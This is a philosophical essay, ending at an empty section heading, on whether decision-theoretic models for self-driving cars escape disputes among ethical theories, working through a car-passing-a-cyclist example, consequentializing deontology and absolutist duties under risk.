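# Decision theory for autonomous agents and whether it escapes the problems of ethical theories

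## What a decision-theoretic agent needs before it can choose

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its prescriptive branch sets out rules that a rational agent ought to follow, and economists, statisticians and engineers apply those rules to problems such as pricing insurance, treating an infection and steering a robot. An autonomous agent is a machine that selects its own actions without a person directing each one, and the usual example is a self-driving car. Engineers can build such a car to follow decision theory directly. The car compares the available manoeuvres, estimates how likely each is to end well or badly, and carries out the one with the best score.

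Some engineers and philosophers see a further attraction in this design. Moral philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about which acts are right without settling the question. If a car could choose well by calculating with probabilities and losses, its designer might not need to wait for them to agree. Whether this hope is sound depends on what someone must put into the calculation before it can produce an answer.

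### The parts of a decision model

A decision model needs a list of acts, which are the options open to the agent. It also needs a list of states of the world, which are possible conditions the agent does not control and may not know about, such as a cyclist being about to swerve. An outcome is the model's description of what results from a given act in a given state. Each state has a probability, and each outcome has a utility, a number that represents how strongly the agent should prefer it. A decision rule then uses the probabilities and utilities to select an act.

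The best-known rule is to maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

Here a is an act, P(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of doing a in s. Σ means adding up the products for all the states.

Eggleston (2017), in *Decision Theory*, illustrates the arithmetic with a doctor who must choose between two antibiotics during an outbreak. The conventional drug is certain to eradicate the disease partially. The experimental drug has a 30 per cent chance of eradicating it completely and a 70 per cent chance of doing nothing. If the step from partial to complete eradication is worth three times as much as the step from no change to partial eradication, we can assign utilities of 5 to complete eradication, 2 to partial eradication and 1 to no change.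 The conventional drug then has an expected utility of 2 and the experimental drug 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2, so the doctor should use the experimental drug. Utilities of 27, 21 and 19 would give the same result, because only the relative sizes of the gaps matter. But if complete eradication is worth only twice the smaller step, the utilities become 4, 2 and 1, the experimental drug's expected utility falls to 1.9, and the doctor should use the conventional drug, although the medical facts are the same.

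A car makes many choices a minute, and each one alters the situation in which it makes the next. A Markov decision process, or MDP, extends the model to such sequences. In an MDP a "state" is the agent's present situation, which the agent knows. The model gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s will lead to state s′, and this probability depends on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. Each step brings a reward R(s, a), which does the work of a utility. The designer also sets a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Solving the process means finding a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy picks, in each state, the action that reaches the maximum in this equation:

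V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The value function V gives the discounted total of rewards that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible. A car that hangs back behind a cyclist for two seconds may therefore score better than one that pulls out at once, because hanging back can lead to higher rewards later.

Roff (2018) points out in *The folly of trolleys* that MDPs suit settings the agent can observe fully, such as a board game. A car cannot observe the road fully, because its sensors have a limited range, a lorry can hide a pedestrian, and the scene changes while the computer is still processing the last reading. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. Since the agent does not know which state it is in, it keeps a belief, which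 is a probability distribution over the states, and revises it after every action and observation. Its policy assigns actions to beliefs. In 2018 Roff thought this was the most likely mathematical model for self-driving cars, and cited a system that used it to estimate when to pass a slower vehicle. Large POMDPs are often intractable, so engineers use approximations, which are not guaranteed to find the best act. A POMDP improves the car's estimate of whether the cyclist will swerve, but somebody still has to supply the rewards, including how much a collision counts.

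### A car behind a cyclist

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car approaches from the opposite direction. The self-driving car can wait behind the cyclist, with some risk of being hit from behind. It can make a close pass, staying in its lane but leaving the cyclist little room. Or it can make a wide pass, which gives the cyclist room but takes the car across the centre line. The table gives each person's risk of serious injury per ten million manoeuvres. The figures are invented to keep the sums easy.

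| Act | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Expected injury cost | Time cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | $0.15 | $0.40 | $0.55 |
| Close pass | 4 | 0 | 0 | $0.40 | $0 | $0.40 |
| Wide pass | 1 | 2 | 2 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |

The designer has set the cost of a serious injury at $1 million, whoever suffers it, and the cost of the delay at $0.40. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) cites US Department of Transportation guidance that values travel time at $13.30 per person per hour, so $0.40 would correspond to a wait of about 108 seconds. Waiting leads to 1.5 injuries per ten million manoeuvres, which gives an expected cost of $0.15, or $0.55 with the delay included. A close pass leads to 4 injuries per ten million, or $0.40, and a wide pass to 5, or $0.50. If utility is simply cost with a minus sign, the close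 pass has the highest expected utility and the car should squeeze past. The cyclist then faces eight times the risk they would have faced if the car had waited, and nobody else faces any.

### Ethical theories and the ways people differ over them

Many readers will feel that something has gone wrong there. An ethical theory is a general account of which acts are right and why. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is whichever produces the greatest total well-being. Kantian ethics, after Immanuel Kant, permits people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and forbids them to use one another merely as means. Contractualism holds that the right principles are those people would agree to under fair conditions, in John Rawls's version, or those nobody could reasonably reject, in T. M. Scanlon's. A utilitarian might accept the addition in the table and question only whether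 dollars measure well-being. A contractualist would ask whether the cyclist could reasonably reject a principle that lets cars brush past her to save a stranger forty cents' worth of time.

Rawls used the term "reasonable pluralism" for the fact that reasonable citizens continue to hold different moral and religious doctrines, and argument does not bring them to agree. He responded with a theory of public reason, which concerns the reasons citizens may use to justify laws to one another. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* describes a similar situation for machine designers. According to the paper, utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based theories are often equally defensible, and nobody has convincingly shown that one of them defeats the rest.

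Value pluralism is the claim that there are several basic values and none reduces to another. It could be true even in a society where everyone agreed about values. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a pluralist theory for self-driving cars, "Ethical Valence Theory", which gives weight both to good results and to special obligations, such as those a car might have towards its passenger.

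Finally, moral uncertainty means not knowing which ethical theory is correct. It differs from uncertainty about facts, because a designer who knew every number in the table's risk columns could still be morally uncertain. A convinced utilitarian who thinks well-being is the only basic value has no moral uncertainty and rejects value pluralism, but her neighbors may be Kantians, and the car she designs will drive on their street too.

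Decision theory is not among the ethical theories above because, as Eggleston explains, moral theories draw on its concepts but it is not itself a distinct moral theory. Fairness, justice and individual rights are largely absent from it. One could take that absence as a sign of impartiality, or as a sign that decision theory has to get its moral content from somewhere else.

### The neutrality claim

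The neutrality claim is that decision theory lets a designer avoid choosing among ethical theories. Its defenders can argue that the likelihood of a collision and the severity of the injuries can be measured, and that Kantians and utilitarians both accept that rationality requires consistent choices. On this view, the designer still needs numbers for how much the outcomes matter, but she can take these from the law, official guidance or public surveys, much as a bridge engineer takes a safety factor from a building code. She can then build a machine that acts consistently on figures for which other people are responsible, without refuting Kant or endorsing utilitarianism.

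It is hard to find an author who defends the claim in quite those words. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* presents a popular version, reporting that the people who build the cars care little about whom a car should hit and aim to minimise the risk of any collision. But minimising collisions already means adopting a utility function, and a crude one, in which every collision counts the same. It also does not match what people want. In an experiment by the researcher Sebastian Krügel and a colleague, participants departed significantly from mere collision avoidance and were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users.

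Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, goes further. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many writers have adapted this to cars that must hit somebody. Davnall argues that the physics of braking and tyre grip determine what the car should do, because braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, whatever the outcome. If that is right, the car does not need ethics to choose in such a case. But the argument covers only one kind of emergency, and Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, object that it fails even there when the obstacles are at different distances. It also requires an act that is least risky for everyone. The car behind the cyclist has no such act, because waiting is safest for the cyclist and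 passing closely is safest for the passenger, while the oncoming driver is equally safe either way.

A defender of neutrality would most naturally cite Goodall, a transport engineer. He thinks the trolley problem has some use but is a poor guide to driving, because it offers two options with certain results. A real car might calculate a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear. Goodall proposes treating such cases as risk management, which means assigning each bad event a magnitude, multiplying it by the event's probability, and comparing the totals for each manoeuvre.

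Goodall's main illustration comes from a Google patent. A car has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and could move to the left lane to see better. The patent gives each risk of moving a penalty, which is its magnitude multiplied by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, for a penalty of 1. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, for a penalty of 2. Interference with a planned right turn has a magnitude of only 50 but is certain if the car means to turn, so its penalty is 50, far more than the 6.5 for all the crash risks together. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples, but they show how heavily the decision depends on such numbers. Crash data could in principle confirm the 0.001 per cent probability, but it is much less clear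 what data could confirm that hitting a pedestrian is 2,000 times as bad as interfering with a planned turn.

Goodall argues that the method lets investigators trace the car's calculation after a crash and lets engineers adjust the settings. He adds that it always recommends some act, whereas ranked rules may conflict, or may make a car accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of avoiding a collision when it could have braked and had a much milder one. These advantages support risk management over rigid rules and opaque software, but they don't show that the method is morally neutral. Goodall says outright that it rests on utilitarianism. A car programmed only to maximise safety would, he notes, always hit the motorcyclist with the helmet if it had to hit one of two. He also worries about a car that keeps away from trucks by moving closer to small cars, which shifts risk from one group of drivers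 to another without anyone's consent. He wants the magnitudes to reflect society's preferences, and he wants developers to consult ethicists.

Geisslinger and colleagues recommend an "ethics of risk", which they present as another ethical theory alongside duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They prefer it largely for practical reasons, because it handles uncertainty, applies to every driving situation and is well suited to programming and explanation. These are good reasons for an engineer to prefer it, but they do not bear directly on whether the resulting acts are right.

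Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp come closest to neutrality in how they measure harm. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), they expressly decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. They score harm by the estimated probability that a crash causes an injury at or above a fixed grade of severity, which they calculate from speeds, masses and angles. This avoids an unpleasant comparison, and a car can seldom predict which of the two will occur anyway. But a single threshold gives a death and a survivable injury above it the same weight, which plenty of people would reject. Elsewhere they leave the moral settings open. Their planner weighs several principles for sharing risk, and they say that the weights and the maximum acceptable risk should come from a social consensus of all road users, which may never arrive if reasonable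 pluralism is a lasting fact.

Evans and colleagues intend to be neutral between moral theories. They offer a computational approach flexible enough for a range of moral positions and leave the "right" policy open. Under their theory, however, the car may not add up the claims of different people, which rules out the calculation in the table above and, with it, the ordinary utilitarian method. They also say that the car acts on whichever principle its human designers have chosen. An engineer who adopts their system must therefore choose a moral theory or have someone else choose one for her.

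### Roff's argument about the value function

Roff shares Goodall's impatience with trolley problems but goes further, arguing that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help." A car that runs on a POMDP makes a long series of choices under uncertainty, never a single decision with known results, and it learns which choices are good from a reward signal. To teach it the right response to a dilemma, engineers would have to run it through the dilemma hundreds or thousands of times, specifying before each run what counts as right.

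On this view, people make the moral choices when they give the system its objectives and value functions. When two objectives conflict, such as saving energy and keeping the passenger comfortable, an engineer must rank them or decide how much of one to give up for the other. The choice of mathematical method also favours some kinds of behaviour over others. Roff extends the point beyond crashes to privacy, fairness, the layout of cities and whether car-based delivery will reach poor districts that lack grocery shops.

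Roff's argument needs one technical refinement. People directly choose the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and the algorithm computes the value function from these, so it still depends on their choices. With that refinement, the argument seriously weakens the idea that a machine could discover what is right by optimising. It weakens the neutrality claim less, because a defender can agree that someone must set the rewards but add that there may be an uncontroversial way to set them.

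### The shared-problems argument

A fuller argument has to close off that reply. The shared-problems argument tries to show that a decision model meets the same disagreements as an ethical theory, and it has four premises:

1. A decision model gives no advice until someone has specified its outcomes, probabilities, utilities and decision rule.
2. Neither the facts nor the axioms of rationality fix one specification.
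3. The specifications that they leave open recommend different acts.
4. Choosing among those specifications means taking sides where reasonable ethical theories differ.

Almost by definition, an agent cannot use a decision model to choose an action if the model's parts are missing. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* describes how much a utilitarian machine would need: a list of options, the probabilities and foreseeable consequences of each, and utilities that can be compared between people.

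The argument depends more on the premise about facts and axioms. The axioms of rational choice are conditions on how preferences fit together. For instance, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A car that preferred injuries to delays could meet every such condition. Facts about accidents rule out that car only if we also assume that injuries are bad. Nobody disputes that assumption, but it doesn't settle how much delay is worth accepting to avoid an injury. The decision rule is also open. As Eggleston recounts, Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Harsanyi had these people maximise expected utility, and they chose utilitarianism. Rawls had them pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and they chose a principle that favours the worst-off. A defender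 of neutrality may answer that surveys could fill the gap by measuring what people want. Roff argues that such studies reveal what people think, which may differ from what morality requires. Deferring to the survey is then a further choice that needs its own justification.

In the example of the car and the cyclist, each of the three acts can come out best, depending on how the designer fills in the specification, even though the risks to each person stay the same. If she values the delay at $0.20 instead of $0.40, waiting has the lowest cost, at $0.35. If she keeps the $0.40 but forbids any avoidable manoeuvre that exposes one person to a risk above 3 in ten million, the close pass is ruled out and the wide pass is best, at $0.50. Geisslinger and colleagues use a cap of this kind in their 2022 planner, and illustrate it with a car that must stay behind a cyclist because overtaking would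 exceed the limit. On a wide and empty road, however, one manoeuvre may be both the safest for everyone and the quickest, so the dollar value placed on an injury doesn't affect the choice. The argument applies only where the specification does affect the choice, and how often that happens in driving is an empirical question.

Of the four premises, the one about taking sides is the easiest to challenge. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a research seminar, Fisher, List and colleagues note that competing moral theories can often support the same recommendations while explaining them differently. They leave open whether a machine needs to get only the recommendations right, or the explanations too. If recommendations are enough, a designer might look for a specification that utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists can all accept for their own reasons, without taking a side among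 their theories. Or she might leave the choice to a legislature. But the report also warns that a manufacturer who implements one moral code may impose one culture's morality on another. And where the theories disagree about the act itself, as they may over the close pass, any setting that decides the matter will fit some theories and conflict with others, whoever chooses it.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that a designer cannot escape the disagreements that ethical theories face openly by switching to decision theory. It does not follow that decision theory is useless for building cars, that every specification is as good as every other, or that decision theory is at a disadvantage against ethical theories.

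## Choosing outcomes, and whether duties fit into them

A decision model can take account only of what its outcomes include. In the cyclist example, the close pass had the lowest cost because the designer had counted the passenger's delay. If she leaves the delay out, waiting costs $0.15, the close pass $0.40 and the wide pass $0.50, so the car stays behind the cyclist. A close pass also frightens a cyclist, even when nobody gets hurt. If she restores the delay and adds $0.20 to the close pass for the fright, the close pass costs $0.60, waiting $0.55 and the wide pass $0.50, so the car crosses the centre line. The car's choice changes each time, although the probabilities and the cost of an injury stay the same.

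Leaving an item out has the same effect on the choice as listing it and giving it no weight. An engineer may omit fright for a good practical reason, such as that no sensor detects it, but the car will drive as if she had judged fright unimportant.

Larger omissions are harder to notice. In *Enter Technico*, a review of Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book on regulating self-driving cars, Hölzer (2025) points out that a system built to minimise crashes may move risk from people inside vehicles to pedestrians and cyclists. The number of crashes can fall while the distribution of risk gets worse, and a model whose outcomes include only the number cannot represent that change. Hölzer also mentions that poor and rural people may have no access to the cars and that drivers may lose their jobs. No single manoeuvre causes these harms, so even a careful description of each manoeuvre's outcomes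 would omit them.

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar defines an outcome as a full description of the world, including the world's history and the fact that the agent performed the act. No car's computer could hold such a description, so the designer has to shorten it, and decision theory does not determine which parts to keep.

### How finely to divide outcomes

A more detailed description can also distinguish outcomes that would otherwise count as the same. Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair compare two kinds of emergency. In the first, a self-driving car can swerve to save a larger group at the expense of a smaller one. In the second, the brakes of an empty car fail as it approaches five pedestrians, and the only way to save them is to steer a small self-driving car into its path, which kills the passenger. Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that the car may swerve but that nobody may use the passenger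 as a barrier. Suppose the swerve also kills one person and saves five. Any utility function must then score both interventions equally if outcomes include only the number of deaths. It can score the second much lower if outcomes also include the use of a person as an obstacle.

The same device handles the difference between causing harm and allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. A designer who agrees with her can list "the car killed someone" and "the car failed to prevent a death" as separate outcomes with separate utilities, while one who thinks that only the death matters will merge them. Neither is making a technical mistake, and they could not use crash data to decide which description to use.

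Even people who share the verdicts dispute the distinctions. Hölzer notes that no proposed explanation for allowing the swerve and forbidding the sacrifice has won general acceptance. In 1985 Judith Jarvis Thomson defended the bystander who diverts the tram in the trolley problem, but she withdrew that judgement in 2008. Hölzer suggests that engineers could respond by ruling out redirection, and argues that a car facing a crash should brake by default. This rule is simple to program, but it too gives more weight to the difference between hitting whoever is ahead and steering into someone else than to the number of people hurt.

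If every difference between outcomes may count, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity, the axiom of rational choice that forbids preferences from running in a circle. The axiom then sets no limit on how much detail a designer may add to outcomes. Suppose a car waits when the alternative is to pass closely, passes closely when the alternative is to pass widely, and passes widely when the alternative is to wait. Its preferences appear to run in a circle. But someone could defend the car by saying that waiting instead of passing closely is a different outcome from waiting instead of passing widely, and could split the other two outcomes in the same way. There are then six outcomes, each of which appears in only one of the three choices, so the circle disappears. Any other pattern of choices could be defended in the same way.

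John Broome, a philosopher and economist, proposed that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This restriction blocks the trick when the added detail is trivial, but somebody has to judge what is trivial. Sometimes the rejected alternative plainly matters. Playing golf on a quiet afternoon is not the same as playing golf while a child drowns nearby, and a good model would not merge the two. The axioms therefore constrain a car's behaviour only once someone has decided which differences matter. This supports the second premise of the shared-problems argument, that facts and axioms together do not fix one specification, even where the axioms looked strongest.

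### Rewriting duties as values

If outcomes can include the act itself, a designer may be able to fit any ethical theory into the model. Consequentialism is the family of theories, including utilitarianism, on which an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. Deontological theories sometimes forbid bringing about the best outcome, because doing so would break a promise or kill an innocent person, and at other times permit a person to do less than the best.

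Philosophers "consequentialise" a theory of this second family when they find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes the standard method from James Dreier, which is to take whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence.

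Dreier's recipe must be adjusted so that the ranking of outcomes can differ from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains why with an example in which Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. If every broken promise is equally bad, Abe should break his, because one broken promise is better than two. But according to common sense, he should keep it. To get that verdict, Abe's ranking must place his own breach below two breaches by others. Philosophers call such person-specific rankings agent-relative.

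Applying this to machines requires deciding who the agent is. Suppose the empty car with failed brakes and the small car with a passenger belong to one fleet and run the same software. If each car is a separate agent, the small car would be causing a death to prevent another agent from causing five. If the whole fleet is one agent, it will kill somebody whatever it does. Foot thought that the driver of a runaway tram, who is in the same position, may choose the lesser harm. By her reasoning, the fleet might be allowed to sacrifice the passenger, although anyone who opposes using people as barriers would still object.

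The form of decision theory is close to neutral between ethical theories, since Kantian duties and utilitarian sums both fit it. But the usual procedure for filling it in, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, ranks the outcome of every act that the original theory permits above the outcome of every available act that it forbids, so a designer must know what the theory permits before she can write down the utilities. The encyclopedia adds that the same trick works in other directions. One could "Kantianise" utilitarianism by stipulating that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure, and no one would conclude from this that Kantian ethics is neutral.

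Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, makes a related point with a soldier whose captain orders him to plant a flag on a hill. The soldier wants to follow orders and believes that these are his orders, so he maximises the expected satisfaction of his desires by climbing the hill. He had no earlier desire to plant a flag there, and the order explains why doing so has a high utility for him. A duty can explain an agent's utilities in the same way, so an agent can maximise utility without being a consequentialist.

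Deontologists still have a practical reason to do the rewriting. Lazar is a deontologist who wants his theory to cover decisions under risk, and expected utility is the best-developed method for such decisions. He also worries that engineers are already building artificial agents on probability theory and decision theory. He warns that "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists" unless deontologists develop a decision theory of their own.

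### Theories that no single ranking reproduces

Brown shows that the rewriting does not always work. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and that in every choice the right options are exactly those at the top. He then proves that a moral theory fits the definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It gives the same verdicts to any two agents who face the same options.
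- It never leaves an agent with only wrong options.
- If it ever counts x right and y wrong when both are available, it never counts y right when x is available.

A theory with strict individual rights can require people facing the same pair of worlds to choose differently, because it forbids each person to kill one innocent even to stop someone else from killing two. One reply is that everybody should still maximise the same thing, "the good relative to me". Brown answers that any theory representable in this way fits many such rankings equally well, so there is no single ranking to maximise. Nolan still counts agent-relative theories as consequentialist and thinks the dispute is mainly about terminology. It makes little practical difference to a car designer, who can give her car its own utility function whatever philosophers call the result.

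Absolute prohibitions can leave an agent with nothing right to do. If violating a right is always wrong, and every available act violates somebody's right, then every available act is wrong. A ranking of finitely many options always has something at the top, so it cannot reproduce that verdict. A person in this position might accept that she will do wrong whatever she does, but the designer of a self-driving car must still decide what the car will do, even if it only carries straight on. She has to rank the wrongs, and a theory of absolute prohibitions may give her no way to do so.

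Brown illustrates the remaining condition with a theory that requires only good enough results. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being of the best available act. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 and 120 are right and 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cut-off drops to 80, so both 100 and 80 are right. The option worth 80 has gone from wrong to right even though the option worth 100 was available both times. If a ranking puts 80 below 100, an agent that always picks the highest-ranked option will never pick 80 when 100 is available. A designer building a car that follows this theory would therefore have to change the decision rule, because changing the utilities would not be enough.

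Brown also tests a theory for people who deny that anyone can compare one person's well-being with another's. It forbids an act only if some alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose three options give two people well-being of (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The option (1, 0) is wrong, because (2, 0) is better for the first person and no worse for the second, while (0, 1) is right. Without (2, 0), both remaining options are right, so this theory too breaks the condition about x and y. It might appeal to an engineer who did not want to say whose injury matters more.

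Lazar finds a further limit in the freedom to do less than the best. Suppose you may divert a trolley from ten people towards two, and you may save your son instead of ten strangers if you can stop only one of two trolleys. Most people would still say that you may not divert a trolley from your son onto two strangers. These judgements clash if all reasons are weighed on a single scale. If saving ten outweighs killing two, and saving your son outweighs saving ten, then saving your son should outweigh killing two. Lazar's solution is to give reasons two kinds of strength, so that a reason may be strong enough to justify an act without being strong enough to require it. He keeps probabilities and utilities but gives up the rule that one must always maximise. The example matters for cars if they owe their passengers anything like what a parent owes a child. Evans and colleagues suggest this when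 they allow for special obligations towards passengers.

The axioms themselves are also in dispute. Lazar thinks that deontologists may well violate transitivity, and cites a case from Frances Kamm. You may go golfing instead of saving a drowning child at high personal risk, and you may break an appointment to save the child, but you may not break the appointment to go golfing. Nida-Rümelin (2005), in *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik* ("Decision Theory and Ethics"), defends the opposite view. He imagines someone choosing among three acts, each certain to produce a different state of the world. She likes the first state best, but the act that leads to it is theft, so she prefers the second act. Her preferences among states are transitive, and so are her preferences among acts. He blames the standard practice of identifying an act with its consequences, which makes it logically impossible to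 prefer the result of stealing and still prefer not to steal.

These positions are less opposed than they look. Kamm's case concerns what a person may do, and someone who may do several things can still have consistent preferences among them. The case is a problem, though, for a designer who derives a utility function directly from a list of permissions. Nida-Rümelin's case of the thief who won't steal is no longer a problem once the descriptions of outcomes include the theft.

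Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) argue in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of the ethical theories that rival consequentialism, but other versions less easily. It is "not exclusively consequentialist", in their words, but not necessarily ethically neutral either. This counts against the simple claim that decision theory is neutral, because a designer who adopts the standard model makes some ethical theories easier to build than others before she assigns any utilities.

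They add that a model may give the right answers and still lose the motivation behind the theory. For a car, this weakens an advantage Goodall claims for risk management, that investigators can trace the calculation after a crash. If the designer has encoded a duty as a penalty of 5,000, the trace will show that number but not why the car had the duty, and someone would still have to explain that to an injured cyclist.

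### Ranking life above everything else

Absolute duties are among the hardest to fit into outcomes. *Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) gives an example that many moral theorists accept, that you should always save a life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. This instruction is clear when the results are certain, but what to do is much less clear when the rescue has only a one-in-a-million chance of success.

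The trouble comes from continuity, one of the axioms from which theorists derive the rule of maximising expected utility. If an agent prefers outcome A to outcome B and B to outcome C, continuity requires that for some probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the agent be indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.

Let A be arriving on time, B arriving two minutes late, and C a death on the way. Set u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0 and u(C) = −L, so that the step from B down to C is L times as large as the step from A to B. The gamble is exactly as good as B when

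p − (1 − p) × L = 0, that is, when p = L / (1 + L)

If L is ten million, the agent is indifferent when the chance of death is about 1 in ten million. A larger L makes the acceptable chance smaller, but as long as L is finite, some chance of a death is small enough to accept for the sake of two minutes. An agent that ranks life above everything else accepts no such chance. For that agent, the gamble is worse than B at every p below 1, and at p = 1 the gamble is A, which it prefers to B. No probability makes the agent indifferent between the gamble and B, so continuity fails and no ordinary utility function represents its preferences.

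A designer might try making L infinite. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* mentions recasting an absolute ban on lying this way, with each agent assigning infinite disvalue to her own lies. This works tolerably when outcomes are certain. Under risk, however, every act with any chance of causing a death has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the car treats a one-in-a-billion risk the same as an even chance.

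A lexical ranking avoids that particular failure. It ranks acts by their probability of causing a death and uses delay, comfort and other considerations only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letters only when the first letters match. If we pretend that the injuries in the cyclist example are all deaths, the car waits, because waiting has the lowest total risk at 1.5 in ten million. It would wait for an hour if the cyclist did. But every journey carries some chance of killing someone, and a car in a garage carries almost none, so the ranking would also keep the car parked unless a passenger needed a hospital or somebody would face greater danger if the car stayed put. Exact ties hardly ever occur on real roads, so only the risk of death would affect what the car did.

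People who say that life is priceless still drive to the shops, even though driving carries a tiny risk of killing someone. Perhaps nobody seriously ranks life above everything else, or perhaps these people mean something narrower, such as that no one may knowingly kill a person for convenience. That duty doesn't cover tiny risks, and it is hard to say when a risk stops being tiny.

### A limit on the probability of doing wrong

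An absolutist can allow the car to drive by applying the duty only when the probability of breaching it is high enough. Requiring certainty would be too strict, since almost nothing on a road is certain and the duty would hardly ever apply. The natural solution is a threshold between zero and certainty. Jackson and Smith (2006) give the standard objection to this in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*.

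In their case, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. If he is trying to kill them, shooting him may be justified. If he has no idea what he is doing, he is innocent, and the duty not to kill the innocent applies. Suppose this duty applies only when the chance that he is innocent is above 5 per cent. If the chance is 4 per cent, you may shoot him.

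If a second skier on another slope threatens another ten people, and he too has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the first, then shooting him is also within the limit when considered alone. But the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so if you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is 7.84 per cent, which is over the limit. Each shot is permitted, but shooting both is not. If saving ten people is a duty, you ought to fire each shot and ought not to fire both. The verdict depends on whether we count the two shots as two acts or as one.

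Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual persons and should not be applied to sums of persons. On their view, the relevant risk is that of wronging each particular skier, which is 4 per cent whether you fire once or twice. No skier faces the combined risk of 7.84 per cent, so it violates nobody's rights, and you may shoot both.

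The reply is persuasive where the risks fall on different people, and driving would be hard to justify without something like it. In the cyclist example, a close pass has a 4 in ten million chance of seriously injuring the cyclist. A fleet that made ten million such passes, each beside a different cyclist, would have about a 98 per cent chance of seriously injuring at least one. Almost any limit on the fleet's combined risk would keep it off the road. But risks that fall on the same person do add up. If such cars closely passed the same commuter 5,000 times a year, her yearly risk of serious injury would be about 1 in 500. Cars that applied a cap to each manoeuvre, like the one that Geisslinger and colleagues propose, would not detect this unless they kept records, and even the individualist reply does not specify the period over which to add up one person's risks.

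Lazar's approach avoids the clash by weighting every moral reason by its probability, with no threshold. Suppose that killing an innocent skier counts as much as losing fifteen lives, and that a guilty skier's death counts for nothing. One shot then counts as losing 0.04 × 15 = 0.6 lives and saves ten, while two shots count as losing 1.2 and save twenty. If each shot is worth firing, firing both is too. But the duty is no longer absolute, because with these weights you may shoot a skier who is certainly innocent to save sixteen people, though not to save ten.

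Lazar also objects to a related threshold, which lets an agent ignore very improbable states. He imagines a firefighter who is deciding whether to start a controlled burn and may disregard any state with a probability below 1 per cent. The probability of bad weather may be well above 1 per cent, but she can divide that state into smaller ones by how far the wind shifts and how many degrees the temperature rises, until each is below the limit and she can disregard them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the same problem under the name "partition sensitivity". A car that ignored improbable swerves could likewise ignore all swerving if its designer sorted swerves finely enough by angle.

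Lazar's own proposal keeps some of what makes thresholds attractive. He thinks killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim was innocent, because taking a greater risk shows greater disrespect. He includes this in the utilities and doesn't change the probabilities. Outcomes then have to include what the agent believed as well as what happened. A car that hit a pedestrian after estimating a 40 per cent chance of doing so would have produced a worse outcome than one that hit her after estimating 1 per cent, even if her injuries were identical. Some people will agree, and others will think the two outcomes are equally bad, which is again a disagreement about how finely to divide outcomes.

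The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that critics have accused consequentialism, as well as duty-based theories, of having no plausible way to deal with uncertainty. But the absolutist's difficulty with risk is particularly awkward for a car designer, because cars constantly impose small risks of death.

### The German and European rules

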